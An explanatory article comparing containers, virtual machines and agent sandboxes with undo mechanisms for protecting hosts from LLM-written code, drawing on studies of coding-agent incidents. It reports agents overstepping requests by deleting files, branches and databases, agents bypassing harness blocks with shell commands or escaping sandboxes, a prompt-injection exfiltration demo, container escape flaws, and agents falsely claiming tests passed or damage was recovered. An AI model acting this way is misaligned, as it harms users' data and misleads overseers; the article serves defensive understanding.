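# Isolation and undo for running LLM-generated code: containers, virtual machines and hosted sandboxes compared

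## What isolating generated code means, and what undoing it means

Large language models can write computer programs, and many products now let them run those programs. The code may be wrong, or it may bring in hostile code written by other people. Two kinds of protection limit the damage. Isolation restricts in advance what running code can read, change or contact. Undo returns data, or a whole system, to an earlier state after the code has run. The two protect against different harms, so a setup with only one leaves some harms unaddressed.

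### The agent loop and the user's rights

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as one long text, called the prompt. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list files. The program runs the requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

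*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment, but notes that the boundary is not always sharp. A harness also applies permission rules. In the paper's example, a research agent can search and read in a browser automatically, but needs the user's approval to sign in or submit a form.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents usually have two sorts of tool for working on files. ("YOLO mode" is the nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.) Built-in tools do fixed jobs such as reading or editing a file. The harness carries these out itself, so it can check every path against its rules. The shell tool passes an arbitrary command line to the operating system. The harness can check the command's text against a list of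 forbidden patterns, but its rules for the built-in tools do not apply to what the command does. In several of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, a harness refused to let an agent read a file with the built-in tool, and the agent then printed the same file with the shell command `cat`.

A shell command written by a model normally has all the rights of the person who started the agent. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On Linux, every running program is a process, and every process carries numbers that identify a user and the user's groups. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's numbers, and the system uses them to decide which files the process may open. The user starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell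 starts the command, so the command runs under the user's number. That number doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote the command.

Developers can change this arrangement by running the commands in a sandbox, meaning any restricted environment for running code, but many do not. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the harness projects it examined ran code with full process privileges and no sandbox, while 31% used containers. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, lists Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode among those that run commands in the local shell without isolation. Zhong and colleagues record a container option for Gemini CLI, but the user has to switch it on.

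### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

Forms of isolation differ mainly in where they place the boundary between the generated code and the host, the machine that needs protecting. Where that boundary can go depends on the role of the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory, devices and processes, and an ordinary program cannot open a file or reach the network without it.

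A system call is a program's request to the kernel. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes system calls as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel. They include `open`, `rename`, `unlink` (which deletes a file) and `connect` (which opens a network connection). Whether an agent deletes a file with the command `rm` or a few lines of Python, the kernel receives `unlink` or a closely related call. A limit on system calls therefore holds however the model writes the command. A list of forbidden command strings doesn't, because the model can always write the same deletion another way.

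A container is a group of processes that have their own tree of files, and usually their own network settings, and cannot see the rest of the machine. They still use the host's kernel. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the package from which a container starts should hold only the program's own executables and libraries. The host's kernel supplies everything else. This makes containers light and portable, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let code out, so the bulletin tells operators to guard against "escape" from a container.

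A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code inside it makes system calls to that guest kernel, which works with simulated disks and network cards. A monitor program on the host provides those devices, as gVisor's *Security Model* describes. (gVisor isolates code differently, by answering a container's system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel.) *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of isolation software, traced system calls on the host and found none of the calls that code made inside small virtual machines, because the guest kernels had handled them. An attacker who takes over a guest kernel must still break through the monitor to reach the host.

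### One task, two harms

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up a project folder. The agent assumes the directory `old_runs` is no longer needed and deletes it, but it held the only copy of last year's measurements. The agent then reinstalls the project's packages to check that everything still builds. One package contains a script that reads the developer's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other machines, and sends it to a stranger's server.

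The story is invented, but both halves are plausible. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Their leading example is a malicious package whose build script reads an SSH key, and they note that attackers have already targeted coding agents through compromised packages.

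Suppose the agent now runs in a container. The project folder is the only part of the developer's disk inside it, and a network rule allows traffic only to the package registry. The script finds no key, and it could not send one to the stranger's server anyway. But the measurements are still lost, because the agent needs write access to the folder to tidy it, and that access covers the measurements as well as the leftovers. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that any setup that makes the project folder writable still allows changes to the code in it. It adds that any setup with egress, meaning network traffic from the sandbox to the outside, can still leak data that the agent can read.

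The key's safety depends on settings that a user may never look at. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, sandboxed commands could by default write only inside the working directory but could read nearly the whole computer. Under those defaults, the script in the example could open the key, and only the network limits could stop it from sending the key to the stranger. The guide says that both kinds of limit are necessary, because stolen files can leave the machine without network limits, and hostile code can alter system files to regain network access without file limits.

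If the developer has no container but does have a checkpoint, a saved state of the folder from before the session, restoring it brings the measurements back. This works whatever caused the agent to delete them, such as a misread instruction or a badly quoted file name. The main attraction of undo is that nobody has to foresee the error.

Restoring the checkpoint does not undo the theft of the key. As Zhong and colleagues write, "A leaked credential cannot be unread". The developer can cancel the key and issue a new one, which stops future use but does not reverse what the thief has already done. Every checkpoint also restores only a certain set of things, called its recovery boundary, and leaves everything else as it is. Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes to files. Anthropic states that they do not cover actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployed services, and refers users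 to permission rules for those.

Undo also requires someone to notice the harm while the saved state still exists. Among the reports analysed by Zhong and colleagues that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases typically involved the silent theft of credentials. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than a missing folder. People who file public reports have mostly noticed something, so the true share of unnoticed harm could well be higher.

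Harnesses can also ask the developer for approval before each command, which Anthropic distinguishes from isolation. Permission modes determine whether a tool call runs, and isolation restricts what the command can access once it runs. In the example, the prompt would show a routine request to install packages but not the script. Zhong and colleagues found that such uninformative prompts were among the causes of harm in their reports, as were users turning approval off altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

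### GoEx and the case for checking outcomes

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people check a language model's actions after they run instead of before. People were verifying a model's code or proposed action before it ran, which the paper calls "pre-facto validation", but code is notoriously difficult to understand by reading. In "post-facto validation", the action runs and a person then judges the result. The developer in the example would compare the folder before and after instead of studying a long shell script line by line. The comparison is easier, provided that the folder is where the harm would be.

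Running code first and judging the result afterwards makes sense only if a bad result can be reversed or tolerated. The proposal therefore depends on two things, the first of which is undo. Patil and colleagues want undo wherever it is possible, but acknowledge that keeping several versions of a system's state uses memory and computing time. To reduce this overhead, they suggest grouping actions and placing checkpoints between the groups. They also want users to be able to demand atomicity, which means that either every step of a task succeeds or the system returns to its state before the task began.

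How much can be undone depends on how much access the software has. Software with full administrator rights over a file system or a database can reverse its changes. With an email service such as Gmail, it can use only the operations the service offers. It can make a deletion reversible by copying the message locally first, but there is no similar workaround for an email sent to the wrong person, which is the running example Patil and colleagues use.

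For actions like that one, they fall back on damage confinement, which means limiting permissions so that the worst outcome of an irreversible action is tolerable. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. They describe this as a way to quantify the user's appetite for risk. In their example, someone may accept that an agent could send a pizza to the wrong address but still refuse to let it deal with their bank. Their software implements both undo and damage confinement, using version control for files, transactions for databases, reversal calls for online services and a local store that releases only the credentials a task needs.

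To confine damage, somebody has to work out before the agent starts which actions can't be undone and how bad each could be, so the proposal doesn't leave all the checking until afterwards. It moves the person's attention from individual lines of code to the list of permissions, which is probably a better use of it because one permission covers many commands.

Patil and colleagues raise two objections to relying on containers. One is that users often want their real system changed. If the agent tidies a copy of the folder inside a container, the developer's own folder stays untidy, and copying the result back would also carry over the wrong deletion. Giving the container write access to the real folder solves this for files but leaves them exposed. It does not help someone who wants the agent to change the operating system's settings, which is the case the paper mentions.

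Their other objection is that isolation does not show that the result is what the user asked for. Requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so even a perfectly isolated agent can misread one such as "clean up this folder", which leaves open what counts as rubbish. I think this is the stronger objection, because no improvement in containers would answer it.

Neither objection is a reason to avoid containers, and the software in the paper uses them. It runs calls to online services in a container built with Docker, a widely used container tool, and tests some reversal actions in a container before relying on them. Patil and colleagues call isolation "one facet" of running such systems safely. If anything, they overstate its protection when they write that containers guarantee isolation, since Chandramouli and colleagues had warned about container escapes seven years earlier.

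They also concede that checking the outcome is not always better, that their advocacy of it is "somewhat philosophical", and that running an action before anyone has approved it could be unacceptable in many applications. Tasting a cake is probably a better test than reading the recipe, but with an audit report it may be preferable to check the process. The stolen key is like the audit report, because the theft changed nothing in the tidied folder. A developer who inspected the folder and ran the project's tests would find nothing wrong.

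GoEx, a 2024 design proposal with working open-source software, reports no measurements of how often undo succeeds or how much harm confinement prevents. Later work includes measurements. *AI Code Sandboxes* compared isolation products by running the same fixed workloads in each. For undo, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent what each command did to the files. Agents given this information detected and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them.

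Those results support judging outcomes, at least for changes to files. To protect secrets, YoloFS instead asks the user for permission by default before a command accesses the home directory, where the SSH key is, because reading the key can't be undone.

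## Working out what the code could damage

The protection a setup needs depends on what the agent's code can reach, what could make it do harm, and what kind of harm would follow. Working these out, which security engineers call threat modelling, comes before choosing software.

### What the agent can reach

In the earlier example, the agent's commands could reach the measurements, the SSH key and the rest of the home directory, as well as the computer's programs and settings and every remote system for which the machine held a password or access token. Remote systems are easy to forget, and a backup of the developer's computer would not undo damage to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository, another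 uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, on a live database.

It helps to note beside each asset whether it has a copy that the agent cannot reach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which an agent erased a company's live database together with its backup, which was on the same storage volume. It also matters whether a stranger could do harm just by reading the asset, as with the SSH key.

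A rule meant to protect an asset is a poor reason to leave that asset off the list of what the code could damage. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 public episodes in which a coding agent did something its user thought it could not or would not do. In one, a Gemini CLI user had written rules against dangerous commands, and the tool listed 14 of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. Controls were plainly broken in this way in only 3 of the 30 episodes. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. Yan chose the episodes for their detail, so these counts are not estimates of how often controls fail, but they are a good reason to test a rule before relying on it.

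Yan also recorded the damage each action could have done, separately from the damage it did. The user restored the deleted branch from a remote copy, but any work that existed only on that computer would have been lost. In 13 of the 30 episodes, the action could have affected credentials, outside services or live systems, or been irreversible. Yan found actual damage that was critical or irreversible in 3. A threat model should be based on the damage that could have happened, since the next user may not have a remote copy.

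### Where the trouble comes from

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of honest mistake, neither of which involves an attacker. In the first, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In the second, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. When a user wrote "cancel my job", one agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest matching name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

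Qu and colleagues measured how often agents overstep when given harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are rubbish. A third, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted it. The full test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios with traps that a careless agent would fall into more often than a careful one, so these rates don't describe everyday work. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for harmless tasks that provoke overstepping, found it in 19.51% of cases across 20 pairings of product and model.

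On matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped its limits in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state them, and in none when it did. Stating the limits takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but nothing enforces them. In one of Yan's episodes, a user asked Gemini CLI to touch only old, unused files and to show them before deleting. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup.

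Injected instructions are commands that an attacker plants in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's request and may follow them. One of the reports gathered by Zhong and colleagues describes a demonstration in which a web page containing injected instructions led the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to read a project's password file and use its browser to send the contents to an attacker's site. The agent had ordinary access to both the file and the browser, so the attack needed no flaw in the operating system.

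A malicious dependency can do damage without fooling the model. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a program uses, and it runs with the same rights as the rest of the program. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on 32 packages that the software company Red Hat published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The attackers had got into the publishing process, so the altered packages carried authentic signatures. In another attack, which Microsoft (2026) analysed in July, the hostile code ran as soon as a program imported the package, so the common precaution of stopping packages from running scripts during installation would not have helped.

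Attacks of this kind can be large, and they can destroy data as well as steal it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, counted 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages published through one hijacked account in a wave on 19 May 2026. It also cited a press report that another package compromised that day, `durabletask`, contained a program that wipes Linux disks.

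Finally, code may attack the sandbox itself, looking for flaws that will let it out. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, cites an OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper describes the hack as inadvertent. An agent can break out without a hostile aim, because the sandbox is in the way of its task. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Claude Code got past a list of forbidden paths, a sandbox and a kernel rule to finish its work. Anthropic also names the danger of a model pursuing its own goal, which it said it did not currently see in practice.

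Prasakis argues that it doesn't matter why an agent turns hostile, and designs for an adversary with full rights inside the sandbox. This is a sound basis for choosing isolation, since a barrier that stops a deliberate attack will also stop an accident, but it may provide more protection than a particular user needs. Someone who runs only their own trusted code and worries about a mistaken `rm` can accept a weaker barrier than someone who regularly installs strangers' packages. The cause of the damage also matters for undo, because hostile code can seek out saved copies, while a mistake usually affects them only if they are in its path.

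Considering only attackers would miss much of the harm on record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents of many kinds. Of these, 184 involved real harm to someone, including 92 attacks in the wild and 87 failures with no adversary.

### The study of 290 misuse reports

Zhong and colleagues give the most detailed account of how coding agents damage files. They collected 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports comprise 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 product forum posts, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

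The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact). To label impacts and causes, they first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, producing the first labels for the 190 that they had not analysed by hand. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

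These impact figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports that did not give the relevant detail. Among reports with a known operation, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise corrupting files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Among those with a known location, 42% involved harm outside the project: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. A checkpoint of only the project folder would not have covered any of the harm outside it.

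Among reports where it was known whether the damage could be undone, 40% described permanent loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%). In another 31%, the damage was easy to undo, often with one version-control command, and in the remaining 29%, recovery took substantial effort. Making a copy first did not always prevent loss. One agent copied a folder synchronised with Apple's iCloud before deleting the originals, but the copies were empty placeholders, and the deletion destroyed 110 legal documents.

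Agents' own accounts of the damage were unreliable. In reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false claims, including invented test results and recovery steps.

These percentages are shares of reports, not failure rates, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions lie behind the 290 reports. People also report only what they notice and find worth reporting. The 97 reports about Claude Code could reflect its popularity or its busy public issue tracker as easily as its behaviour. The 17% for leaks is especially hard to interpret because demonstrations by security researchers raise it, while users seldom notice real thefts, which lowers it. Kumar and colleagues tested how far such figures depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in their registry in which a generative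 AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. When they removed the ten most prolific sources, the share rose to 40%.

The study also covers only the misuse of files. It doesn't cover damage to remote databases or other people's systems, so the lack of findings about them doesn't mean they are safe.

Zhong and colleagues classified the causes of all 290 reports by whether the model, the harness or the user was responsible. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

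| Part | Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any model cause | 168 |
| | Wrong action: wrong goal, too wide a scope, or a misused tool | 130 |
| | Instructions ignored, or lost from the conversation | 56 |
| | Injected instructions followed | 21 |
| Harness | Any harness cause | 218 |
| | Failed guardrails: rules that the shell bypasses, filters that check only a command's text, ill-fitting sandboxes | 147 |
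| | Fixed policies, too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User | Any user cause | 105 |
| | Automatic approval switched on | 80 |
| | Approval prompts that did not show the effect | 31 |

Some of the model's errors were tiny. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Other errors had little to do with the model's ability. In 28 reports, the harness had shortened a long conversation to fit the model's input and dropped the user's instruction. The researchers point out that a better model alone cannot solve this, because it wouldn't receive the instruction either.

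The harness contributed to more reports than the model did, but this doesn't show that harnesses did more damage, because the count of causes includes the 83 weaknesses and many complaints about prompts and permission rules that had not yet hurt anyone. Sandboxes also blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and repeated offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If a threat model forbids what the work requires, users are likely to turn off the protections based on it.

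### The boundary towards the host and the boundary towards the network

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The "south" boundary lies between the sandbox and the host. It protects the host's running system and its files, except those the user has mounted (made available inside the sandbox). The "north" boundary lies between the sandbox and all other machines, whether on the internet or in the same office. It keeps mounted data from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. Threats cross the north boundary in both directions, since injected instructions and malicious packages enter through it and stolen data leaves through it.

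The division shows which boundaries a given harm must cross. In the earlier example, stealing the SSH key requires crossing both boundaries, but deleting the measurements requires crossing neither because they are in the mounted folder. SideKernel mounts the current folder automatically, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent may "read, edit or destroy anything" in it.

Convenience features create further openings in the south boundary. When a program inside SideKernel starts listening for network connections, SideKernel makes it reachable from the host without requiring approval, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer hostile services. The mounted folder is another opening. Zhong and colleagues cite agents that used their write access to a project to change the code editor's security settings. An editor on the host may then apply those settings,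 so a change made inside the sandbox can later take effect outside it.

A boundary also cannot distinguish mistakes from intended actions in the traffic it is meant to let through. If the task is to update a remote database, the north boundary must allow the connection, which can carry a mistaken deletion as easily as the intended update. The rights attached to the agent's password then limit the harm.

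### Five harms and what helps against them

If hostile code gains lasting control of the host machine, undo is unreliable because the intruder can alter the saved states or the program that restores them. A safe recovery means rebuilding the machine from a copy held elsewhere. Cancelling stolen credentials can also trigger further damage. The SANS Internet Storm Center described a malicious package that steals a GitHub token and then checks every 60 seconds whether the token still works. Once the owner cancels the token, the program runs a command of the attacker's choosing on the owner's machine. Removing the program before cancelling the token prevents this.

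The table assumes that the agent must be able to change the project folder and that the host holds other things of value.

| Harm | What helps | What isolation does | What undo does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or overwriting inside the project | Undo | Little, because the task needs write access to the folder | Restores the files, if the saved copy includes them and the agent cannot reach it |
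| Damage elsewhere on the host | Both | Hides other files or makes them read-only | Restores them only if the recovery boundary extends beyond the project |
| Leaked secrets | Isolation | Keeps secrets out of the sandbox, or blocks the route by which they would leave | Nothing, because nobody can take back what a stranger has read |
| Takeover of the host | Isolation | Puts a barrier between the code and the host, stronger with a separate kernel than with a shared one | Little on the same machine; a rebuild from a clean outside copy removes the intruder but does not recover stolen data |
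| Harm to third parties | Isolation, for connections the task does not need; often neither, for those it does | Blocks unneeded connections; for the rest, only narrow permissions limit the harm | Little, because the affected system belongs to someone else; a compensating action such as a refund sometimes repairs part of it |

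## Running the code in a container

A container can hide the developer's other files from an agent's code, cap the memory the code uses and cut it off from the network. Each of these protections comes from a separate feature of the Linux kernel. Docker turns some of them on by default and leaves others to the user, so two containers on the same machine can differ greatly in what they protect.

### What Docker does when it starts a container

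The command `docker run` sends a request to the Docker daemon, a program that runs in the background. According to Docker, the daemon has root (Linux administrator) privileges unless the user has chosen "rootless" mode. The daemon finds the image (the package of files the container starts from) or downloads it. It then calls runc, a small program that uses the kernel to create the container and then starts the container's command inside it.

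An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. To create a container, Docker stacks these layers read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. When code deletes a program that came with the image, the kernel records the deletion in the top layer and leaves the image unchanged. A mistaken `rm -rf /usr` therefore damages only that container, and a new one from the same image starts intact. Restarting the damaged container doesn't repair it, because `docker start` keeps its earlier changes.

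This protection does not cover mounts. A bind mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the container, and when the code writes to that folder, it changes the host's files directly. The layers would not have protected the measurements in the earlier example, because the project folder was a mount.

Namespaces give the container its own version of parts of the system. One kind provides a separate tree of files, so no path inside the container leads to the developer's SSH key. Another provides a separate list of processes, so the code can't find and stop the developer's editor or database. A third provides separate network interfaces, but Docker connects these by default in a way that lets containers contact each other and external hosts.

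A user namespace maps root inside the container to an ordinary user outside it. Docker supports this mapping but leaves it off by default. Without it, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, which makes an escape more dangerous.

Control groups measure and limit a container's memory use, processor use and disk traffic. They don't restrict the code's access to data. If the user sets the limits, they stop a runaway test from using up the host's memory and a program from endlessly starting copies of itself. Docker sets no memory limit by default.

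Linux divides the rights of root into separate powers called capabilities. A web server that needs a low-numbered port, for example, can have the capability for that and no others. Docker gives containers a few capabilities and drops the rest, so even root in a container can't normally mount a disk or load a kernel module. This blocks the most direct ways of using ordinary administrative commands to take over the host.

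Finally, a filter called seccomp checks each system call. Docker describes the default filter as a list of permitted calls that leaves out about 44 of more than 300. A program that makes one of the omitted calls gets a permission error. Some of these calls would affect the whole machine, for example by restarting it or setting its clock. Others could help a program escape the container. `open_by_handle_at` was used in an old container escape, and Docker blocks the `io_uring` family because attackers can use flaws in it to break out. The filter protects the kernel but does little to protect the user's files, because it has to permit `open` and `unlink`, which nearly every program needs.

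Many Linux systems include AppArmor or SELinux, kernel components that further restrict what a process can access. Docker supplies an AppArmor template, which it describes as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities.

### A hardened command

The following command runs one script with unneeded rights removed. It uses an image, here `project-tools:1.4`, that the developer has already built with the packages the project needs.

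```bash
options=(
  --rm                                    # delete the container afterwards
  --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)"              # ordinary user, not root
  --read-only                             # no changes to the image's files
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=256m                  # temporary files, kept in memory
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD",dst=/work  # the project folder only
  --workdir /work                         # start in that folder
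  --cap-drop ALL                          # no capabilities
  --security-opt no-new-privileges        # no gaining rights later
  --memory 2g                             # at most 2 GB of memory
  --pids-limit 256                        # at most 256 processes and threads
  --network none                          # no network
)
docker run "${options[@]}" project-tools:1.4 python tidy.py
```

The `--user` line runs the script under the developer's user ID, so files it creates in the project folder belong to the developer. If the developer is logged in as root, the script runs as root too, and the line needs a fixed, non-root ID instead.

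With `--read-only`, the script can't replace the programs in the image. Most software needs somewhere to put temporary files, which `--tmpfs` provides. Tools that install packages into system folders will fail, so those packages need to be in the image.

The mount line uses `$PWD`, the current folder, so a developer who runs the command from the home folder gives the container access to everything in it. A second, read-only mount can protect part of a project. Adding `--mount type=bind,src="$PWD/old_runs",dst=/work/old_runs,readonly` would have let the agent in the example read the measurements but not delete them, though the developer would have had to know beforehand that they mattered.

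Docker recommends removing every capability that a program doesn't explicitly need, and a script that edits files usually needs none. The `no-new-privileges` option stops the script from gaining root's rights through programs such as `sudo`, which normally run with the rights of the program file's owner, no matter who starts them.

The limits of 2 GB and 256 processes are starting points, and a large build will need more. The command doesn't limit how much the script writes to the project folder, so the script could still fill the host's disk.

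Turning the network off causes the most practical problems. Package installation and any tests that contact a server stop working. If the task needs them, the developer has to use egress rules to allow chosen destinations. The command also works only with a harness that runs outside the container and sends commands into it, because a harness inside could not reach its model. Putting the whole agent inside means giving the container a network connection and the agent's login. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends that arrangement only for trusted code.

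*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a similar configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The container again runs as a non-root user, with read-only image files, no capabilities and a memory limit. The configuration also limits processor time and temporary storage, and identifies the image by a cryptographic fingerprint so that nobody can substitute a different image under the same name.

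### Mistakes a reviewer can see

A single line in Docker's settings can remove most of a container's protection, whether those settings are in a command, a Compose file (which describes a group of containers) or the `devcontainer.json` file that a code editor reads.

| What the reviewer sees | What the code gains |
|---|---|
| `-v $HOME:/home/dev` or `-v /:/host` | The developer's home folder, or the host's whole disk |
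| `/var/run/docker.sock` as a mount, or `--use-api-socket` | Control of the Docker daemon, and through it the host |
| `--privileged`, or `privileged: true` | All capabilities and all the host's devices, with no system-call filter |
| `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` | The system calls that the filter would block |
| `--network host` or `--pid host` | The host's network interfaces or its list of processes |
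| `-e API_KEY` or `--env-file` | Any secrets in those variables |
| `-p 8080:80` | A port that other machines can reach; `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:80` keeps it on the host |

People usually mount the home folder because a tool needs a settings file or a download cache from it. The code can then also read the SSH key and edit the scripts that the developer's shell runs outside the container at the next login. Mounting only the required file, read-only, avoids both problems.

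The Docker socket is the file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon. Developers mount it in an agent's container so that the agent can build and test other containers. The daemon normally runs as root and will mount any host folder on request, so code that can use the socket can access the host's entire disk. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the daemon. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because a program can still send commands through it.

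People often turn on privileged mode as a quick fix for a permission error. Docker states that a container with this option "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. Docker suggests adding only the missing capability with `--cap-add` instead.

### The kernel that all containers share

Even a careful configuration depends on the software that enforces it, including runc and the shared kernel. Because runc needs high privileges to set up each container, a flaw in it can expose the host, as a kernel flaw can. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel.

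In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three serious flaws in runc. All involved `/proc`, a directory through which the kernel publishes information and accepts settings. While setting up a container, runc did not check thoroughly enough that certain files were the ones it expected. An attacker could substitute other files at that moment and make runc expose or change kernel settings it should have protected. Each flaw could lead to a complete escape from the container, and two affected every known version of runc.

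Runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix the flaws with more than 20 patches, which required deep changes to the program. The maintainers had told software vendors about the flaws on 16 October. Ubuntu announced its own fixes in *USN-7851-1* (2025), dated 4 November, the day before Sarai's public post. Sarai reported that crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, seemed to have similar flaws and that their developers were preparing patches.

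To exploit the flaws, an attacker needed a container with specially arranged mounts, typically from a malicious image. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can also arrange mounts, and Sarai confirmed that this was enough. Running only trusted images therefore protected developers only if they also avoided building untrusted Dockerfiles. An agent that downloads a stranger's project and builds its Dockerfile can expose the developer to this attack.

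No single hardening measure would have blocked all three flaws. A non-root user with `no-new-privileges`, or a user namespace that leaves out the host's root, would have blocked two. Rootless mode would have blocked most of what the third allowed. AppArmor and SELinux would have helped much less, because the third flaw let an attacker bypass them.

The "Copy Fail" kernel flaw, which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, was harder to guard against. It let an ordinary user with access to one type of socket change the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read (Docker, 2026). The host and all its containers share those copies, so an attacker in one container could affect programs elsewhere on the machine. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017, and code in a default container could reach it. The attack required neither root nor any special capability, so most of the hardened command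 above would not have helped.

The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix. According to the security company Wiz, attackers used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May. In version 29.4.2, Docker tried to block the socket with its system-call filter, but the filter couldn't inspect the details of an older system call that creates the same socket. So Docker blocked the older call completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and blocked the socket through AppArmor and SELinux instead. On a host with neither, programs can still create the socket through the older call until somebody updates the kernel, which Docker calls the real fix.

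A container's protection therefore depends as much on updates to the kernel, Docker and runc as on the options in the command. Even with a good configuration, the sandbox is weak if the machine has gone unpatched for a year.

### Sandboxes built into coding tools

Several coding agents can restrict shell commands without Docker. On Linux they mostly use Bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces without a daemon or an image. Some use Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files for itself and the programs it starts. On macOS they use the built-in Seatbelt. All three rely on the host's kernel, as containers do.

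A command sandbox starts with the user's own system and restricts access to it, whereas a container starts from an image and has none of the user's files until someone mounts them. The sandbox is convenient because the developer's compilers and settings are already there, but it usually leaves secrets readable. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's Linux sandbox lets commands read the whole file system but write only to selected folders. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read the home folder by default, but Anthropic now offers a setting that blocks this.

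Whether a tool switches its sandbox on, and what happens when a command fails inside it, varies a good deal.

| Tool | Sandbox by default | Mechanism | Rerunning a failed command outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | Yes, normally after approval | OpenAI |
| Cursor | On | Landlock | Yes, after asking the user | Zhong and colleagues |
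| Claude Code | Off | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | Yes, unless the user disables it | Anthropic |
| VS Code Copilot | Off | Bubblewrap | None listed | Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Docker | None listed | Zhong and colleagues |
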